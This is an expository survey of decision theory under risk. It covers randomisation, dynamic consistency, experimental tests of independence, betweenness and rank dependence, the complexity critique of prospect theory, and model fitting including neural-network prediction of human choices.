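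If Ann has linear utility and w(p) = p², heads and tails are each worth $11.11 to her when Bob plays heads with probability 2/3. Tossing a fair coin between them is worth only $8.33, and every other mixture is also worse than a definite choice. Since Ann never randomises, the game has no equilibrium. *Existence and Dynamic Consistency of Nash Equilibrium with Non-expected Utility Preferences* (Dekel, Safra and Segal, 1991) discusses a similar game and a solution by Vincent Crawford. Crawford treats the probabilities as each player's beliefs about what the other will do. If Bob thinks Ann is equally likely to choose heads or tails, and Ann thinks Bob will choose heads with probability 2/3, neither has a reason to change their choice or needs to toss a coin.

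### Do people choose to randomise?

In *Stochastic Choice and Preferences for Randomization*, the working version of a 2017 article, Agranov and Ortoleva (2015) asked 80 students in Los Angeles to choose several times between the same pairs of lotteries. In one of the hard questions, the first lottery gave equal chances of 50 cents and $4.50, and the second paid between $1.60 and $2.80. A computer picked one round at random for payment, so a student who varied their answers to a question was in effect choosing a mixture of the two lotteries.

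When other questions separated the repetitions, 90% of the students gave different answers to the same question at least once. This could reflect changing tastes or mistakes. But 71% also did so when they saw a question three times in a row and knew that it would be repeated. Most of these students said they had varied their answers deliberately, often to hedge. Students varied their answers almost only when neither lottery was clearly better. In some rounds they could pay five cents to have the computer choose by tossing a coin, and 29% did so at least once. In a further experiment with ten times the stakes, half the subjects still varied their answers.

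Paying for the toss contradicts betweenness, under which the toss is worth nothing, and rank-dependent utility with a convex w, under which the toss makes the person worse off. A concave w allows paying for the toss but rules out Allais's choices. The students who varied their answers were also more likely to make Allais-type choices, and Agranov and Ortoleva note that cautious expected utility predicts this correlation.

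In *Ranges of Randomization* (Agranov and Ortoleva, 2023), subjects compared a fixed option with a list of alternatives and could randomise in every row. Most did so in most questions, over a wide range of alternatives, so near-indifference cannot be the whole explanation. But Adeney ran an experiment to separate the possible reasons for randomising, and attributes most of it to randomness in people's choices and little to a preference for mixtures. It is therefore unsettled how much of this behaviour a model of V should explain.

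### Planning one thing and doing another

Allais's choices cause a different problem when people choose in stages. Suppose someone draws one of 100 tickets and learns only whether its number is above 89:

```
Draw a ticket
├── 1 to 89 (89%): nothing
└── 90 to 100 (11%): choose
    ├── safe: $1 million
    └── risky: 10/11 chance of $5 million, otherwise nothing
```

Planning to take the safe option gives Allais's A4, and planning to take the risky one gives A3. Before the draw, the disappointment-averse person with β = 1 and utilities of 0, 1 and 1.15 prefers A3 (0.0605 against 0.0582), so they plan to take the risky option. If they draw a high ticket, the risky option is worth 0.958 and the sure million is worth 1, so they take the million instead.

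The same problem arises for anyone who makes Allais's choices, whichever model describes them. Replacing "nothing" on the first branch with $1 million turns the two plans into A1 and A2. Such a person then plans to take the safe option in one tree and the risky option in the other. But after a high ticket, the remaining options are the same in both trees. If the person looks only at what can still happen, they must choose the same way in both, and so depart from one of their plans. Economists call a person who always carries out their plan "dynamically consistent", and they call looking only at what can still happen "consequentialism".

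A trader could exploit the disappointment-averse person. Suppose they hold A4 and pay the trader a small fee to exchange it for A3. If they then draw a high ticket, they pay another small fee to exchange the risky option for $1 million. They end up with what A4 would have paid, less two fees if they drew a high ticket and one fee otherwise.

### Risks already borne

In *Dynamic Consistency and Non-expected Utility Models of Choice under Uncertainty*, Machina (1989) rejects consequentialism. His example is the mother described earlier, who would rather toss a coin than give her one treat to either child outright. After the toss, the losing child could ask for another toss, since the mother apparently still prefers tossing a coin to giving the winner the treat. She can reply that the losing child has already had a chance. For Machina, risks that people have borne can still matter after they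 are resolved.

In the ticket example, a person who reasons this way still counts the 89% risk of nothing when they choose. For each option they calculate

V(89% chance of nothing, 11% chance of the option),

which is the comparison between A4 and A3 that they made at the start. They take the risky option as planned and refuse the trader's second offer.

Bradley and Stefánsson, in *Fairness, Ambiguity and Dynamic Consistency*, defend a similar preference for fairness, but object more specifically that a second toss would raise the losing child's overall chance to three quarters and cut the winner's to one quarter. They argue that having a chance is itself a benefit, which the mother would destroy by abandoning her plan. If we include these chances in the description of the outcomes, she can even satisfy consequentialism. This defence is harder to apply to Allais's tickets, because nobody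 has a claim based on the 89 tickets that the person did not draw. A critic can ask why a danger that has passed should make someone give up a sure million.

Dekel and colleagues show that Machina's approach also conflicts with backward induction, which solves a game by starting from the last move and considering only what can still happen there. A player who also counts past risks may move differently. To predict the move, we would need to know the player's history and which parts of it still matter to them.

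### Foreseeing the change or sticking to the plan

The trader succeeds only if the person doesn't foresee the second exchange. A sophisticated person predicts that they would take the million after a high ticket, so they treat A3 as unavailable and refuse to pay for it. Bradley and Stefánsson report that most decision theorists think rationality requires this kind of foresight.

Sophistication avoids the sure loss, but the person gets A4 although they prefer A3, and would pay to fix their choice before the draw. They would also turn down free information, choosing before the draw even if they could first learn whether the ticket is high. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* lists the refusal of free information among the standard worries about theories that drop independence.

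A resolute person instead chooses a whole plan at the start and carries it out. They get A3, but after a high ticket they must pass up a million that they may now prefer. Phade and Anantharam suggest ways to enforce this commitment when a person randomises, such as having a trusted party or a device carry out the result.

The restrictions that dynamic consistency places on preferences therefore depend on the other assumptions. Dekel and colleagues cite results that range from no restriction, under Machina's approach, to expected utility, under Peter Hammond's. Between these, Jerry Green's assumptions imply that people never prefer a mixture to both of its parts, and Gul and Lantto's imply betweenness.

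### Giving up reduction

All these arguments rely on the reduction assumption, which treats a plan as equivalent to the one-stage lottery with the same final probabilities. Segal (1990), in *Two-Stage Lotteries without the Reduction Axiom*, replaces it with compound independence: if L is at least as good as M, replacing M with L as a possible result of the first stage never makes a two-stage lottery worse. Given continuity, the two assumptions together imply expected utility, but Segal shows that either alone is compatible with any preferences over one-stage lotteries.

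This leads to the method that Freeman applied to small bets, which replaces each second-stage lottery with its certainty equivalent and then applies V to the first stage. The disappointment-averse person prefers the sure million to the risky option, so they plan to take it and later do. They can still choose A3 over A4 when each resolves in a single stage.

The method can also restore equilibrium in games. If Ann thinks of her own coin toss as coming before Bob's move, the toss leads to one of two lotteries that are each worth $11.11, so it is worth $11.11 too. Dekel and colleagues prove that an equilibrium always exists when both players see the game this way. One may not exist if players think of their own randomisation as coming second.

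But someone who evaluates lotteries in stages never pays for a coin toss that comes first, as some of Agranov and Ortoleva's students did.

### Learning everything at once

Suppose a person wins $100 if two fair coins both land heads. In Gul's model with linear utility and β = 1, a one-stage 25% chance of $100 is worth $14.29. If the person sees the coins land one after the other, the first coin gives them a 50% chance of a flip worth $33.33, and the whole gamble is worth $11.11. They would pay up to $3.17 to learn both results at once.

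Dillenberger (2010), in *Preferences for One-Shot Resolution of Uncertainty and Allais-Type Behavior*, proves that people who evaluate lotteries in stages always weakly prefer to learn everything at once if and only if they satisfy negative certainty independence. Under this axiom, if a lottery is at least as good as a sure sum, mixing both with a third lottery in the same proportions preserves that ranking. To see why the axiom implies the preference, suppose we replace each second-stage lottery in a two-stage lottery with its certainty equivalent, which leaves the value unchanged. We then put the original lotteries back one at a time, treating everything as a single stage. By the axiom, no replacement lowers the value, and the last one produces the one-stage lottery.

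Disappointment aversion satisfies the axiom when β is at least zero, but people with a β between −1 and 0 prefer gradual resolution. Rank-dependent utility, quadratic utility and betweenness preferences with sufficiently smooth functions satisfy it only when they reduce to expected utility. For example, the person with w(p) = p² values a toss between $25 and the $100 flip at $18.75 when everything resolves at once. When it resolves in stages, the person values it at $25, because both results of the toss are worth $25.

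The axiom is also equivalent to always preferring full information to partial information before acting. Partial information can be worse than none, because it exposes people to disappointment without settling the outcome. Dillenberger cites an experiment by Charles Bellemare and others in which subjects committed to investing the same amount in each of three periods. They invested less when they expected to hear the result after every period than when they expected to hear only the final result. Dillenberger also cites a study by Yoram Halevy in which the choices of about 40% of subjects fitted a model of staged evaluation without expected utility. As a group, these subjects put a higher price on lotteries that resolved at once than on an equivalent lottery that resolved gradually.

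### Replies open to each model's defenders

Any of these replies can be combined with any of the models, because the replies concern how to apply V to a decision tree, though some combinations work better than others.

Defenders of smooth preferences can follow Machina and count risks already borne. They keep the reduction of compound lotteries, so the theorems about local utility functions apply to whole plans. Defenders of rank-dependent utility can argue for resolute choice. If people deliberately weight an outcome by its rank among everything a plan might bring, it makes sense to judge the plan as a whole, because evaluating it in stages would change the ranks.

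One advantage of betweenness is that a person who has tossed a coin to choose between two equally good lotteries has no reason to toss again. Betweenness does not prevent the change of mind in Allais's tree, so its defenders still need one of the replies. Staged evaluation fits well with disappointment aversion when β is positive, because it makes plans consistent and predicts the caution of people who receive frequent news about their investments.

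Tversky and Kahneman offer cumulative prospect theory as a description of behaviour, so its defenders can accept that people sometimes abandon their plans or lose money to a trader. To predict when this happens, the defenders need to specify whether people combine the stages and whether the reference point moves after the first result.

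## Experiments that test the axioms

Some experiments can separate the models without estimating their parameters, by testing for choices that one model allows and another rules out. Violations of independence count against expected utility. Violations of betweenness count against expected utility, weighted utility and disappointment aversion. If an outcome's weight does not depend on its rank, rank-dependent utility and cumulative prospect theory fail, unless their weighting functions are linear. Because people make mistakes, violations count against a model only if they are more frequent or more consistent than mistakes alone would produce.

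### Independence and noise

The best-known evidence against independence includes the common ratio experiment that Kahneman and Tversky published in 1979. Of their 66 subjects, who made hypothetical choices, 86% chose the $3,000 option over the $6,000 option when the chances of winning were high, but 73% chose the $6,000 option when the chances were low.

Later experiments show that such results depend heavily on experimental design. Pavlo Blavatskyy, Andreas Ortmann and Valentyn Panchenko reviewed 81 experiments on the common consequence effect in 2022 and called it fragile. It tends to appear when the prizes are large and hypothetical, when the middle prize is close to the highest one, and when subjects see each lottery as a simple list of probabilities instead of in stages. It tends to reverse when the riskier lottery divides its probability equally between the highest and lowest prizes.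 In 2023 they reviewed 143 versions of the common ratio experiment, with 14,909 observations, and found that this effect also depended on design. It was more likely when the chances of winning in the second pair of lotteries were a small fraction of those in the first.

Noise could explain that last finding. Suppose an expected utility maximiser prefers the safer option in the first pair by 4 units of utility, but misjudges this difference at each choice by a random amount, equally likely to be anything from −5 to 5. They then take the safer option 90% of the time. Dividing all the chances by four reduces the true difference to 1 unit but leaves the errors the same size, so they take the safer option only 60% of the time. If the errors are independent, the person chooses the safer option first and the riskier one second in 36% of cases, and does the opposite in only 6%. Their choices would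 show a strong common ratio effect even though their preferences satisfy independence.

Such noise cannot easily produce Kahneman and Tversky's opposite majorities. If nobody takes their less preferred option more than half the time, an 86% share for the $3,000 option means that at least 72% of the subjects really preferred it. At least half of these people, or at least 36% of the sample, should then choose the $3,000 option in the second pair too. Only 27% did, although with 66 subjects this gap could be due to chance.

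In 2024 Christina McGranaghan, Sprenger and three other economists tested the noise explanation with 900 people online. They asked people to name the sum that would make the two options in each pair equally good, as well as to choose between options. Under independence, this sum is the same in both pairs. Errors that are as likely to raise an answer as to lower it add scatter but no consistent difference between the pairs. The economists found no consistent difference. The same people did show a common ratio effect when they made ordinary choices, but noise could account for it.

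This result weakens the evidence from older experiments, but it does not establish that people satisfy independence. Honda and Sun report that a 2025 study by McGranaghan and others, which linked several kinds of choice, found an underlying preference for the common ratio pattern. The most common pattern in that study also included a preference for mixtures and, for some probabilities, the reverse of the common consequence effect.

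### What remains of fanning out

Machina's Hypothesis II requires indifference curves to fan out everywhere in the probability triangle, so it rules out any reversal of the common consequence effect, including those reported in Blavatskyy and colleagues' review and in the 2025 study. The hypothesis can still describe choices in part of the triangle, especially among poor lotteries.

Disappointment aversion predicts a mixture of fanning out and fanning in, but some evidence contradicts it too. Honda and Sun cite a 2024 study in which a substantial share of the violations of independence were reverse certainty effects, where a person takes the risky option when the alternative is certain but the safer one when neither is certain. Choosing A2 and A4 from Allais's options is an example. This pattern violates negative certainty independence, so it counts against cautious expected utility and against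 disappointment aversion with a positive β. Rank-dependent utility allows it if w is concave.

In a 2025 experiment that Honda and Sun describe, subjects divided a budget among three assets, and the researchers measured how far each subject's choices departed from different requirements of expected utility. For the vast majority of subjects, failures to rank options consistently or to respect dominance were larger than failures of independence. All probabilistically sophisticated models require consistent ranking and respect for dominance, so changing the formula for V cannot explain these failures.

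### Tests of betweenness

To test betweenness, an experimenter asks people to choose between two lotteries, and then between one of them and a mixture of the two. Honda and Sun give the example of someone who prefers a sure $60 to a coin flip between $100 and $20. Mixing 60% of the sure $60 with 40% of the coin flip gives a 20% chance of $100, a 60% chance of $60 and a 20% chance of $20. Under betweenness, this person must prefer the sure $60 to the mixture. Someone who prefers the mixture violates the axiom, perhaps because a 20% chance of the worst prize seems small enough to ignore.

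Camerer and Ho (1994), in *Violations of the betweenness axiom and nonlinearity in probability*, found that violations were widespread and that cyclic preferences did not cause them. The violations were less systematic when subjects saw the mixture in two stages, such as a 60% chance of $60 and a 40% chance of playing the coin flip. Evaluating the mixture one stage at a time can explain this. If someone replaces the coin flip with its certainty equivalent, say $50, the mixture becomes a 60% chance of $60 and a 40% chance of $50. They must then rank it below $60 for sure and above the flip, whatever model they apply within each stage. Camerer and Ho conclude that people do not treat the two descriptions as the same lottery.

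Camerer and Ho also fitted three models to data from nine studies, each adding one parameter to expected utility. One was disappointment aversion, and the other two weighted probabilities, one separately and the other cumulatively. All three fitted much better than expected utility. Abdellaoui and Bleichrodt note that, once Camerer and Ho allowed for random errors, disappointment aversion fitted about as well as prospect theory. This is surprising because disappointment aversion implies betweenness, but Blavatskyy argued in 2006 that random errors could explain most of the violations of betweenness observed until then.

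For example, suppose our noisy expected utility maximiser prefers lottery P to lottery Q by 4 units. Under expected utility, an even mixture of the two is 2 units worse than P and 2 units better than Q. With the same errors as before, the person chooses P over Q 90% of the time and the mixture over P 30% of the time. They choose P over Q and the mixture over P in 27% of cases, which looks like a liking for mixtures. They choose Q over P and P over the mixture in only 7% of cases, which looks like a dislike of mixtures.

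The asymmetry reverses if the experimenter compares the mixture with Q instead. The person then appears to dislike mixtures in 27% of cases and to like them in 7%. A real taste for mixtures should appear in both comparisons, so an experiment that includes only one comparison is weak evidence of one.

The recent evidence against betweenness is harder to attribute to such errors. The 2025 study by McGranaghan and others found a preference for mixtures across a wide range of prizes and probabilities. Some students in Agranov and Ortoleva's experiment also paid for a coin toss, which would be worthless to them if their preferences satisfied betweenness.

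### Is disappointment aversion constant?

Gul's model can also fail when betweenness holds, because it requires the same β for every lottery. Abdellaoui and Bleichrodt found instead that β rises with the chance of the better outcome. Their data came from 40 French students, who chose between sums of money, and 51 Spanish economics students, who considered hypothetical medical treatments that would give them different numbers of years to live. Two of the Spanish students gave unusable answers. The French students knew that one of them would play some of their choices about gains for real money, but the questions about losses were hypothetical.

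The researchers measured each student's utility function, then asked five questions in which the chance of the better outcome increased from one to the next. The table gives the share of students whose answers implied a positive β.

| Chance of the better outcome | Gains | Losses | Years of life |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lowest | 37.5% | 5% | 4.2% |
| Second lowest | 57.5% | 22.5% | 25.6% |
| Middle | 75% | 40% | 74.5% |
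| Second highest | 90% | 52.5% | 83.7% |
| Highest | 97.5% | 72.5% | 91.3% |

If β were constant, each column would stay about the same from top to bottom. Statistical tests rejected a constant β for gains, losses and years of life. One possible reason is that people with little chance of success do not count on it, so failure hardly disappoints them. Of the other disappointment theories Abdellaoui and Bleichrodt considered, only Loomes and Sugden's 1986 theory predicts this increase. In that theory, people compare an outcome with the lottery's expected utility, and their sensitivity grows more than proportionally with the size of the surprise.

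Abdellaoui and Bleichrodt also tried a two-parameter formula in which β varies with the chance of the better outcome. The formula fitted the answers about losses and years of life well, but the answers about gains less well.

The experiment is evidence against Gul's formula, but not against betweenness. Its lotteries had only two outcomes, and other betweenness models, such as Nehring's, can give the better outcome an inverse-S weight. Distinguishing such models from rank-dependent utility requires lotteries with at least three outcomes.

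### Changing an outcome's rank

Bernheim and Sprenger used three-outcome lotteries to test whether weights depend on rank (*On the Empirical Validity of Cumulative Prospect Theory*, 2020). In one version, the lottery gave a 30% chance of $24, a 30% chance of $18 and a 40% chance of a third prize. They raised the $24 prize by $5, then found how much they could take from the $18 prize before the person stopped preferring the new lottery to the original. They repeated this with a different third prize.

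Under expected utility, the third prize does not affect the answer, because it adds the same utility to both lotteries. Under rank-dependent utility, it affects the answer only if it changes the order of the prizes. When the third prize is the best of the three, the weight on $24 is w(0.7) − w(0.4). When it lies between the other two, $24 is the best prize and its weight is w(0.3). The weight on $18 is 1 − w(0.7) in both cases.

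With Tversky and Kahneman's weighting function and g = 0.61, the weight on $24 is 0.164 in the first case and 0.318 in the second, and the weight on $18 is 0.466 in both. If utility is linear, the acceptable cut is $5 times the weight on $24 divided by the weight on $18. This cut almost doubles, from $1.76 to $3.41, when the third prize falls below $24.

We can make the same calculation for disappointment aversion with β = 1. The $18 prize is disappointing when the third prize is $22 or $31, and elating when it is $3. The table compares these predictions with the average answers in Bernheim and Sprenger's experiment and in a later experiment that added a third prize below $18.

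| Third prize | Expected utility | Rank-dependent utility | Disappointment aversion | 2020 result | Later result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Highest (about $31) | $5.00 | $1.76 | $2.50 | $4.34 | $4.39 |
| Middle (about $22) | $5.00 | $3.41 | $2.50 | $4.32 | $4.34 |
| Lowest ($3) | $5.00 | $10.24 | $5.00 | – | $4.47 |

A mildly concave utility function would lower the expected utility predictions to about the observed level. Rank-dependent utility predicts large differences between rows, which curvature alone could not remove.

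Bernheim and Sprenger repeated the test with the chance of the third prize at 10% and 60%. In each case, changing the ranks changed the answers by at most 3%, and the data rule out changes above 7% with 95% confidence. The same subjects had also valued lotteries with two outcomes, and weighting functions estimated from those values imply changes of 22% to 46%.

Weights that do not depend on rank are consistent with rank-dependent utility if w is linear. To rule this out, Bernheim and Sprenger kept the ranks fixed and varied the probabilities. If w were linear, the weights would change in proportion to the probabilities, but they did not. Under the rank-dependent model, the answers imply that w is about 19% less steep between 40% and 70% than between 70% and 90%. The first test implies that w is equally steep over both ranges, so no single w can fit both results.

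The second test also counts against expected utility and disappointment aversion. When the third prize lies between the other two, both models imply that the relative weights on $24 and $18 change in proportion to their probabilities. Bernheim and Sprenger add that the experiment contradicts Kőszegi and Rabin's model. We would expect this, because that model is a case of rank-dependent utility when it respects dominance.

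### Splitting a prize

The two results together seem to support weights that depend only on an outcome's own probability, as in the simplest extension of the 1979 theory. But such weights can make people prefer dominated lotteries. Bernheim and Sprenger therefore tested the effect of splitting a prize, by comparing a chance p of a prize X with two chances of p/2, one for slightly more than X and one for slightly less.

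With their parameters, the separately weighted model predicts that the split makes the lottery distinctly more valuable. Under rank-dependent utility, a tiny split can have only a tiny effect. In the experiment, the split made the lottery distinctly less valuable. A person who values lotteries this way can reject a split lottery even when both of its prizes are slightly better than the original prize, which violates dominance in the opposite direction from the separately weighted model.

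Bernheim and Sprenger suggest that people dislike lotteries with many outcomes because they are harder to understand, and that this dislike adds to the effect of probability weighting. The attraction of certainty could then be an extreme case of a preference for fewer outcomes, since a sure sum has only one.

### The defence of rank dependence

The critics' main objection is that the experiment measured subjects' shortcuts instead of their preferences. Abdellaoui, Li and colleagues (2020), in *A Defense of Prospect Theory in Bernheim & Sprenger’s Experiment*, point out that each subject completed 28 lists containing 980 choices, most of them between nearly identical lotteries. Choosing carefully could change a subject's earnings by only a few dollars. Ramsey had noticed this problem when he proposed inferring beliefs from bets. Small sums keep the curvature of utility from affecting the result,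 but people may not bother to think about them.

One shortcut would be to ignore the third prize because it is the same in both lotteries. The person's answers then could not depend on the prize's rank, even if their preferences did. Bernheim and Sprenger had anticipated this objection and run a smaller experiment in which they raised one prize and cut the other two, so that no prize was the same in both lotteries. They again found no effect of rank. Abdellaoui and colleagues reply that these lotteries were even more complicated and the stakes were still small.

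They also cite two earlier experiments that found rank dependence. In 1997 Elke Weber and Britt Kirsner asked subjects to price lotteries instead of choosing between them, which makes it harder to ignore a common prize. In 2007 Enrico Diecidue, Peter Wakker and Marcel Zeelenberg used larger differences between the payoffs and explained the lotteries with diagrams. They mostly found rank dependence, but some weights changed when the ranks did not, which rank-dependent utility does not allow.

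*A criticism of Bernheim & Sprenger's (2020) tests of rank dependence* (Wakker, 2023) adds that there is little evidence that people dislike lotteries with many outcomes. The purest test changes only how a lottery is described. For example, a 60% chance of $20 can appear as two 30% chances of $20. Wakker counts nine papers in which people mostly preferred the longer description, three in which they mostly preferred the shorter one, and five in which preferences were about evenly split. A probabilistically sophisticated person would be indifferent, because both descriptions give the same lottery.

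Wakker accepts that people violate rank-dependent utility. He lists 59 published violations of prospect theory and thinks some are more serious than Bernheim and Sprenger's. Michael Birnbaum and William McIntosh, for example, found in 1996 that an outcome's weight fell when its rank changed from the middle to the top or bottom, whereas an inverse-S weighting function implies that it should rise. Wakker argues that the theory also has many successes and that no workable replacement exists.

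### The authors' replies

Bernheim, Royer and Sprenger (2022) argue in *Robustness of Rank Independence in Risky Choice* that confusion, tiredness or low stakes would weaken every subtle feature of people's choices. But the subjects' answers in 2020 showed clear probability weighting when the probabilities changed, and only the effect of rank was missing. The result was the same when the analysis included only each subject's first task, before anyone could have become tired.

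They also ran a new experiment in 2021, which produced the later results in the table. It had 697 participants in seven conditions. Participants first drew 18 times from each distribution to get a sense of the probabilities. In six conditions they made nine decisions instead of working through long lists. Some conditions multiplied the prizes by 4 or 16. Extra tasks changed the third prize by $1 so that it differed slightly between the two lotteries. Participants responded to the $1 difference, so they were not ignoring the third prize, but its rank still had almost no effect.

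Wakker objects that most of the new conditions raised the prizes without raising the differences between them, which give people a reason to think. Only one condition with real money had a payoff difference above $5. The difference was $20, and one participant in 20 was paid. Wakker sees signs of rank dependence in that condition. Converted to the original scale, the acceptable cut was $3.52 when the third prize was in the middle and $4.07 when it was the highest. But an inverse-S weighting function predicts a change in the opposite direction. This change is also only about twice its standard error, which could easily happen by chance in one of many comparisons.

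Wakker's other statistical objection is that failing to find an effect does not prove that none exists. This is less convincing for the pooled data, because they are precise enough to detect a change of less than 10%, and the 1992 weights imply that the answer should double or triple. Participants could still have used a shortcut, trading a little less than a dollar for each dollar gained, because the $24 and $18 prizes had equal chances in all seven conditions. The 2020 experiment is less open to this explanation because it also used unequal chances.

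Bernheim and Sprenger published another reply in 2023, and Wakker (2024) disputes it point by point in *A criticism of Bernheim & Sprenger (2023)*. One exchange concerns valuations of lotteries with a single non-zero prize. These valuations cannot separate the curvature of utility from that of w. Bernheim and Sprenger replied that their test with fixed ranks does not use them. Wakker accepts that he had not made this clear and agrees that the test probably reveals a violation of cumulative prospect theory, but he considers it a roundabout version of the known effect of splitting outcomes.

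The two sides also disagree about whether the payoff differences were larger in the 2007 experiment. Wakker, who had mistaken Dutch guilders for euros, now puts the average difference there at about $13 in 2021 prices, compared with $5 in most of the new conditions.

Both sides therefore accept that rank-dependent utility fails for some lotteries with three outcomes. They disagree about how serious the failure is and what should replace the model. The experiments give little reason to trust rank-dependent utility's precise weights for such lotteries, but the alternative that weights each outcome separately fails the test of splitting a prize.

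### The same patterns without risk

All these tests assume that a person's answers reveal how they feel about risk. Oprea (2024), in *Decisions under Risk Are Decisions under Complexity*, tested this assumption by removing the risk. Subjects valued lotteries, such as a 10% chance of $25, and "mirrors" of them. The mirror of this lottery pays 10% of $25, or $2.50, for certain. Its description is as complicated as the lottery's, but it carries no risk, so anyone who values it at anything other than $2.50 has made a mistake.

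Subjects valued the mirrors much as they valued the lotteries. They overvalued mirrors of unlikely gains, undervalued mirrors of likely ones, and showed apparent loss aversion although none of the mirrors could produce a loss. These patterns were often as strong as for the lotteries, and subjects who showed them more strongly for mirrors also did so for lotteries. Oprea concludes that much of the behaviour that prospect theory describes comes from the difficulty of combining several amounts and percentages rather than from a special attitude to risk.

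Banki, Simonsohn and colleagues (2025), in *Decisions under Risk Are Decisions under Complexity: Comment*, attribute the similarity between how subjects valued lotteries and mirrors to confusion about the instructions. They found that the similarity came from the 75% of subjects who had made errors on the comprehension questions. These subjects also violated dominance five to ten times as often as people in earlier studies. The other 25% mostly valued the mirrors correctly. If confusion explains the similarity, the experiment may show only that people value a mirror like a lottery when they mistake it for one.

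In response, Oprea argues that the comment overestimates the confusion and relies too heavily on medians. A median can be correct even if most of the mistakes go in one direction. Among the subjects who made no comprehension errors, the values they gave the mirrors still leaned towards the prospect-theory pattern, and the distribution of those values resembled that of the full sample. In a shorter response, *Reply to Data Colada*, Oprea denies having rejected prospect theory or proposed complexity as a replacement. The theory describes behaviour, and economists have long been unsure what produces that behaviour.

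The size of the effect is disputed, but the effect matters for how we interpret all of these models. Suppose someone with linear utility values a 10% chance of $25 at $5. In the rank-dependent model, w(10%) is then 0.2, twice the actual probability, which looks like a taste for long shots. If the same person values the mirror, which pays $2.50 for certain, at $4, they overvalue it by $1.50 even though it involves no risk. They overvalue the lottery by $2.50, so if the same mistake affects both values, at most the remaining $1 seems to reflect the risk itself.

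The same applies to β, λ and the curvature of u when researchers estimate them from complicated lotteries. A model may predict a person's choices well even if its parameters partly measure mistakes, as long as the person keeps making the same mistakes. But a financial adviser who treats those parameters as measures of what the client wants could recommend insurance or investments that the client would reject after working out what they pay.

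## Fitting the models to choices and markets

To measure how well each model predicts, researchers estimate its parameters from data and compare its predictions with what people chose. A test of an axiom can count against a model, but it does not show how accurate the model's predictions are.

### What a good fit can show

Every model in its basic form ranks lotteries without error, whereas people often answer the same question differently on different occasions. Researchers therefore add an assumption about mistakes. One option gives every choice the same chance of a slip. Another, the logit model, makes slips rarer when one lottery is much better than the other. It sets the probability of choosing A over B at

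1 / (1 + exp[−(V(A) − V(B))/σ]),

where σ measures the size of the errors. With σ = 1, a person picks the better lottery 73% of the time if it is better by one unit, and 95% of the time if it is better by three. The usual estimates are the parameter values that make the observed choices most probable. If the error assumption is wrong, the estimates of u, w or β can absorb the difference and mislead.

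A more general model always fits at least as well as its special cases, but some of the improvement may come from fitting noise, which is called overfitting. One remedy is to penalise parameters. The Akaike criterion, for example, in effect subtracts one for each parameter from the logarithm of the probability of the observed choices under the model. Another remedy is to estimate the model on some of the choices and test how well it predicts the rest. This reveals overfitting, but a model flexible enough to match almost any behaviour can still predict well if there is plenty of data.

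### The comparisons of the 1990s

In 1994 David Harless and Colin Camerer combined 23 data sets containing several thousand choices. For each theory they listed the patterns of choice it allows, then estimated how common each pattern was and how often people made errors. Four theories gave the best trade-offs between fit and simplicity. From most to least flexible, they were a theory in which indifference curves fan out in one region and fan in elsewhere, prospect theory, expected utility and expected value. Expected utility fitted well when both lotteries in a pair had the same possible outcomes, and poorly when they did not.

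In the same year, John Hey and Chris Orme fitted 11 models separately to the choices of each of 80 people, who had answered 100 questions twice. For 39% of them, no other model fitted significantly better than expected utility. Hey and Orme concluded that expected utility plus noise might be a reasonable approximation to behaviour.

Carbone and Hey (1995), in *A Comparison of the Estimates of Expected Utility and Non-Expected-Utility Preference Functionals*, examined whether the model that fits best depends on the task. Forty people answered 94 questions about pairs of lotteries and, on another day, ranked 44 lotteries from best to worst. The table shows how many people each model described best. One of the models, prospective reference theory, averages the stated probabilities with equal probabilities for all possible outcomes.

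| Model | Pairs | Ranking | Both together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expected utility | 18 | 8 | 16 |
| Weighted utility | 10 | 4 | 9 |
| Prospective reference theory | 6 | 2 | 2 |
| Rank-dependent, inverse-S formula | 4 | 8 | 6 |
| Rank-dependent, power formula | 2 | 7 | 5 |
| Expected value | 0 | 10 | 1 |
| Disappointment aversion | 0 | 0 | 1 |

Only four people had the same best-fitting model in both tasks, and for all four it was expected utility. In every model except expected value, the estimated parameters differed significantly between the tasks for about 90% of people. Some of the changes in best-fitting model may be due to chance, since several models often fitted a person almost equally well. But the differences in parameters suggest that people approached the two tasks differently.

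Disappointment aversion did badly, though the comparison may have been unfair to it. Carbone and Hey calculated a gamble's value under the model as the smallest of three weighted averages. This is correct only if β is at least zero, so it misdescribes people who seek elation, whose β is negative.

The data also cast doubt on the assumption that errors have the same spread for every lottery. When a question came up twice, people contradicted themselves 12% of the time on average. Yet in 320 choices where one lottery dominated the other, people chose the dominated lottery only once. When the better option is obvious, people seem to make fewer mistakes than the gap in value alone would suggest.

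### Thousands of choice problems

Researchers who have fewer than a hundred choices per person must assume a formula for w, and often for u too. If they have data on thousands of problems, they can instead let a neural network, a flexible function with many adjustable weights, learn the shapes. *Cognitive Model Priors for Predicting Human Decisions* (2019) attributes the limited success of early attempts to a shortage of data. It proposes training networks first on choices simulated from psychological models, then on a small number of real ones.

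Peterson, Bourgin and colleagues (2021), in *Using large-scale experiments and machine learning to discover theories of human decision-making*, collected choices on 9,831 problems, more than 30 times as many as the largest earlier data set. They built networks that keep the structure of a theory but learn its functions, then trained each on about 9,000 problems and tested it on about 1,000 others. The table shows how often four of the models predicted which gamble most people chose.

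| Model | What it learned | Correct predictions |
|---|---|---|
| Expected utility | A utility function | 81.41% |
| Prospect theory | A utility function and a weighting function | 82.33% |
| Mixture of theories | Two of each, and when to use them | 84.15% |
| Unrestricted network | Any function of the two gambles | 84.81% |

Probability weighting adds less than one percentage point to the accuracy of expected utility, and the learned weighting function overweights small probabilities much less than usual estimates do. The flexibility of a network does not seem essential either. *Decision-Making under Combinatorial Risk* (2026) describes an automated search for short formulas, which found a version of prospect theory that is correct on 82.4% of problems from the same collection.

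The prospect theory in the table weights each outcome's probability separately, like the 1979 theory. Cumulative prospect theory predicted better than this version when Peterson and colleagues trained the models on only as many problems as earlier experiments had used, but slightly worse when they used the full data. Part of the reason may be that cumulative prospect theory rules out violations of dominance, which occur on 14% of the problems in this collection, according to *From Predictive Algorithms to Automatic Generation of Anomalies* (Mullainathan and Rambachan, 2024).

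Another network could value each gamble by any function of its own payoffs and probabilities. It improved on prospect theory by more than prospect theory had improved on expected utility. The largest gain came when the value of a gamble could also depend on the gamble offered with it. A function V of a single lottery cannot include this dependence, so every model compared here fails to capture a predictable part of these choices.

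It is less clear how much of this gain comes from describing preferences better. The networks that value each gamble separately also assume errors of constant size. If people make fewer mistakes in easy comparisons, the size of the errors depends on both gambles, and an unrestricted network can learn this. Prospect theory did especially badly on problems where one gamble was clearly better, and the mixture model handles those problems by predicting a fixed rate of mistakes.

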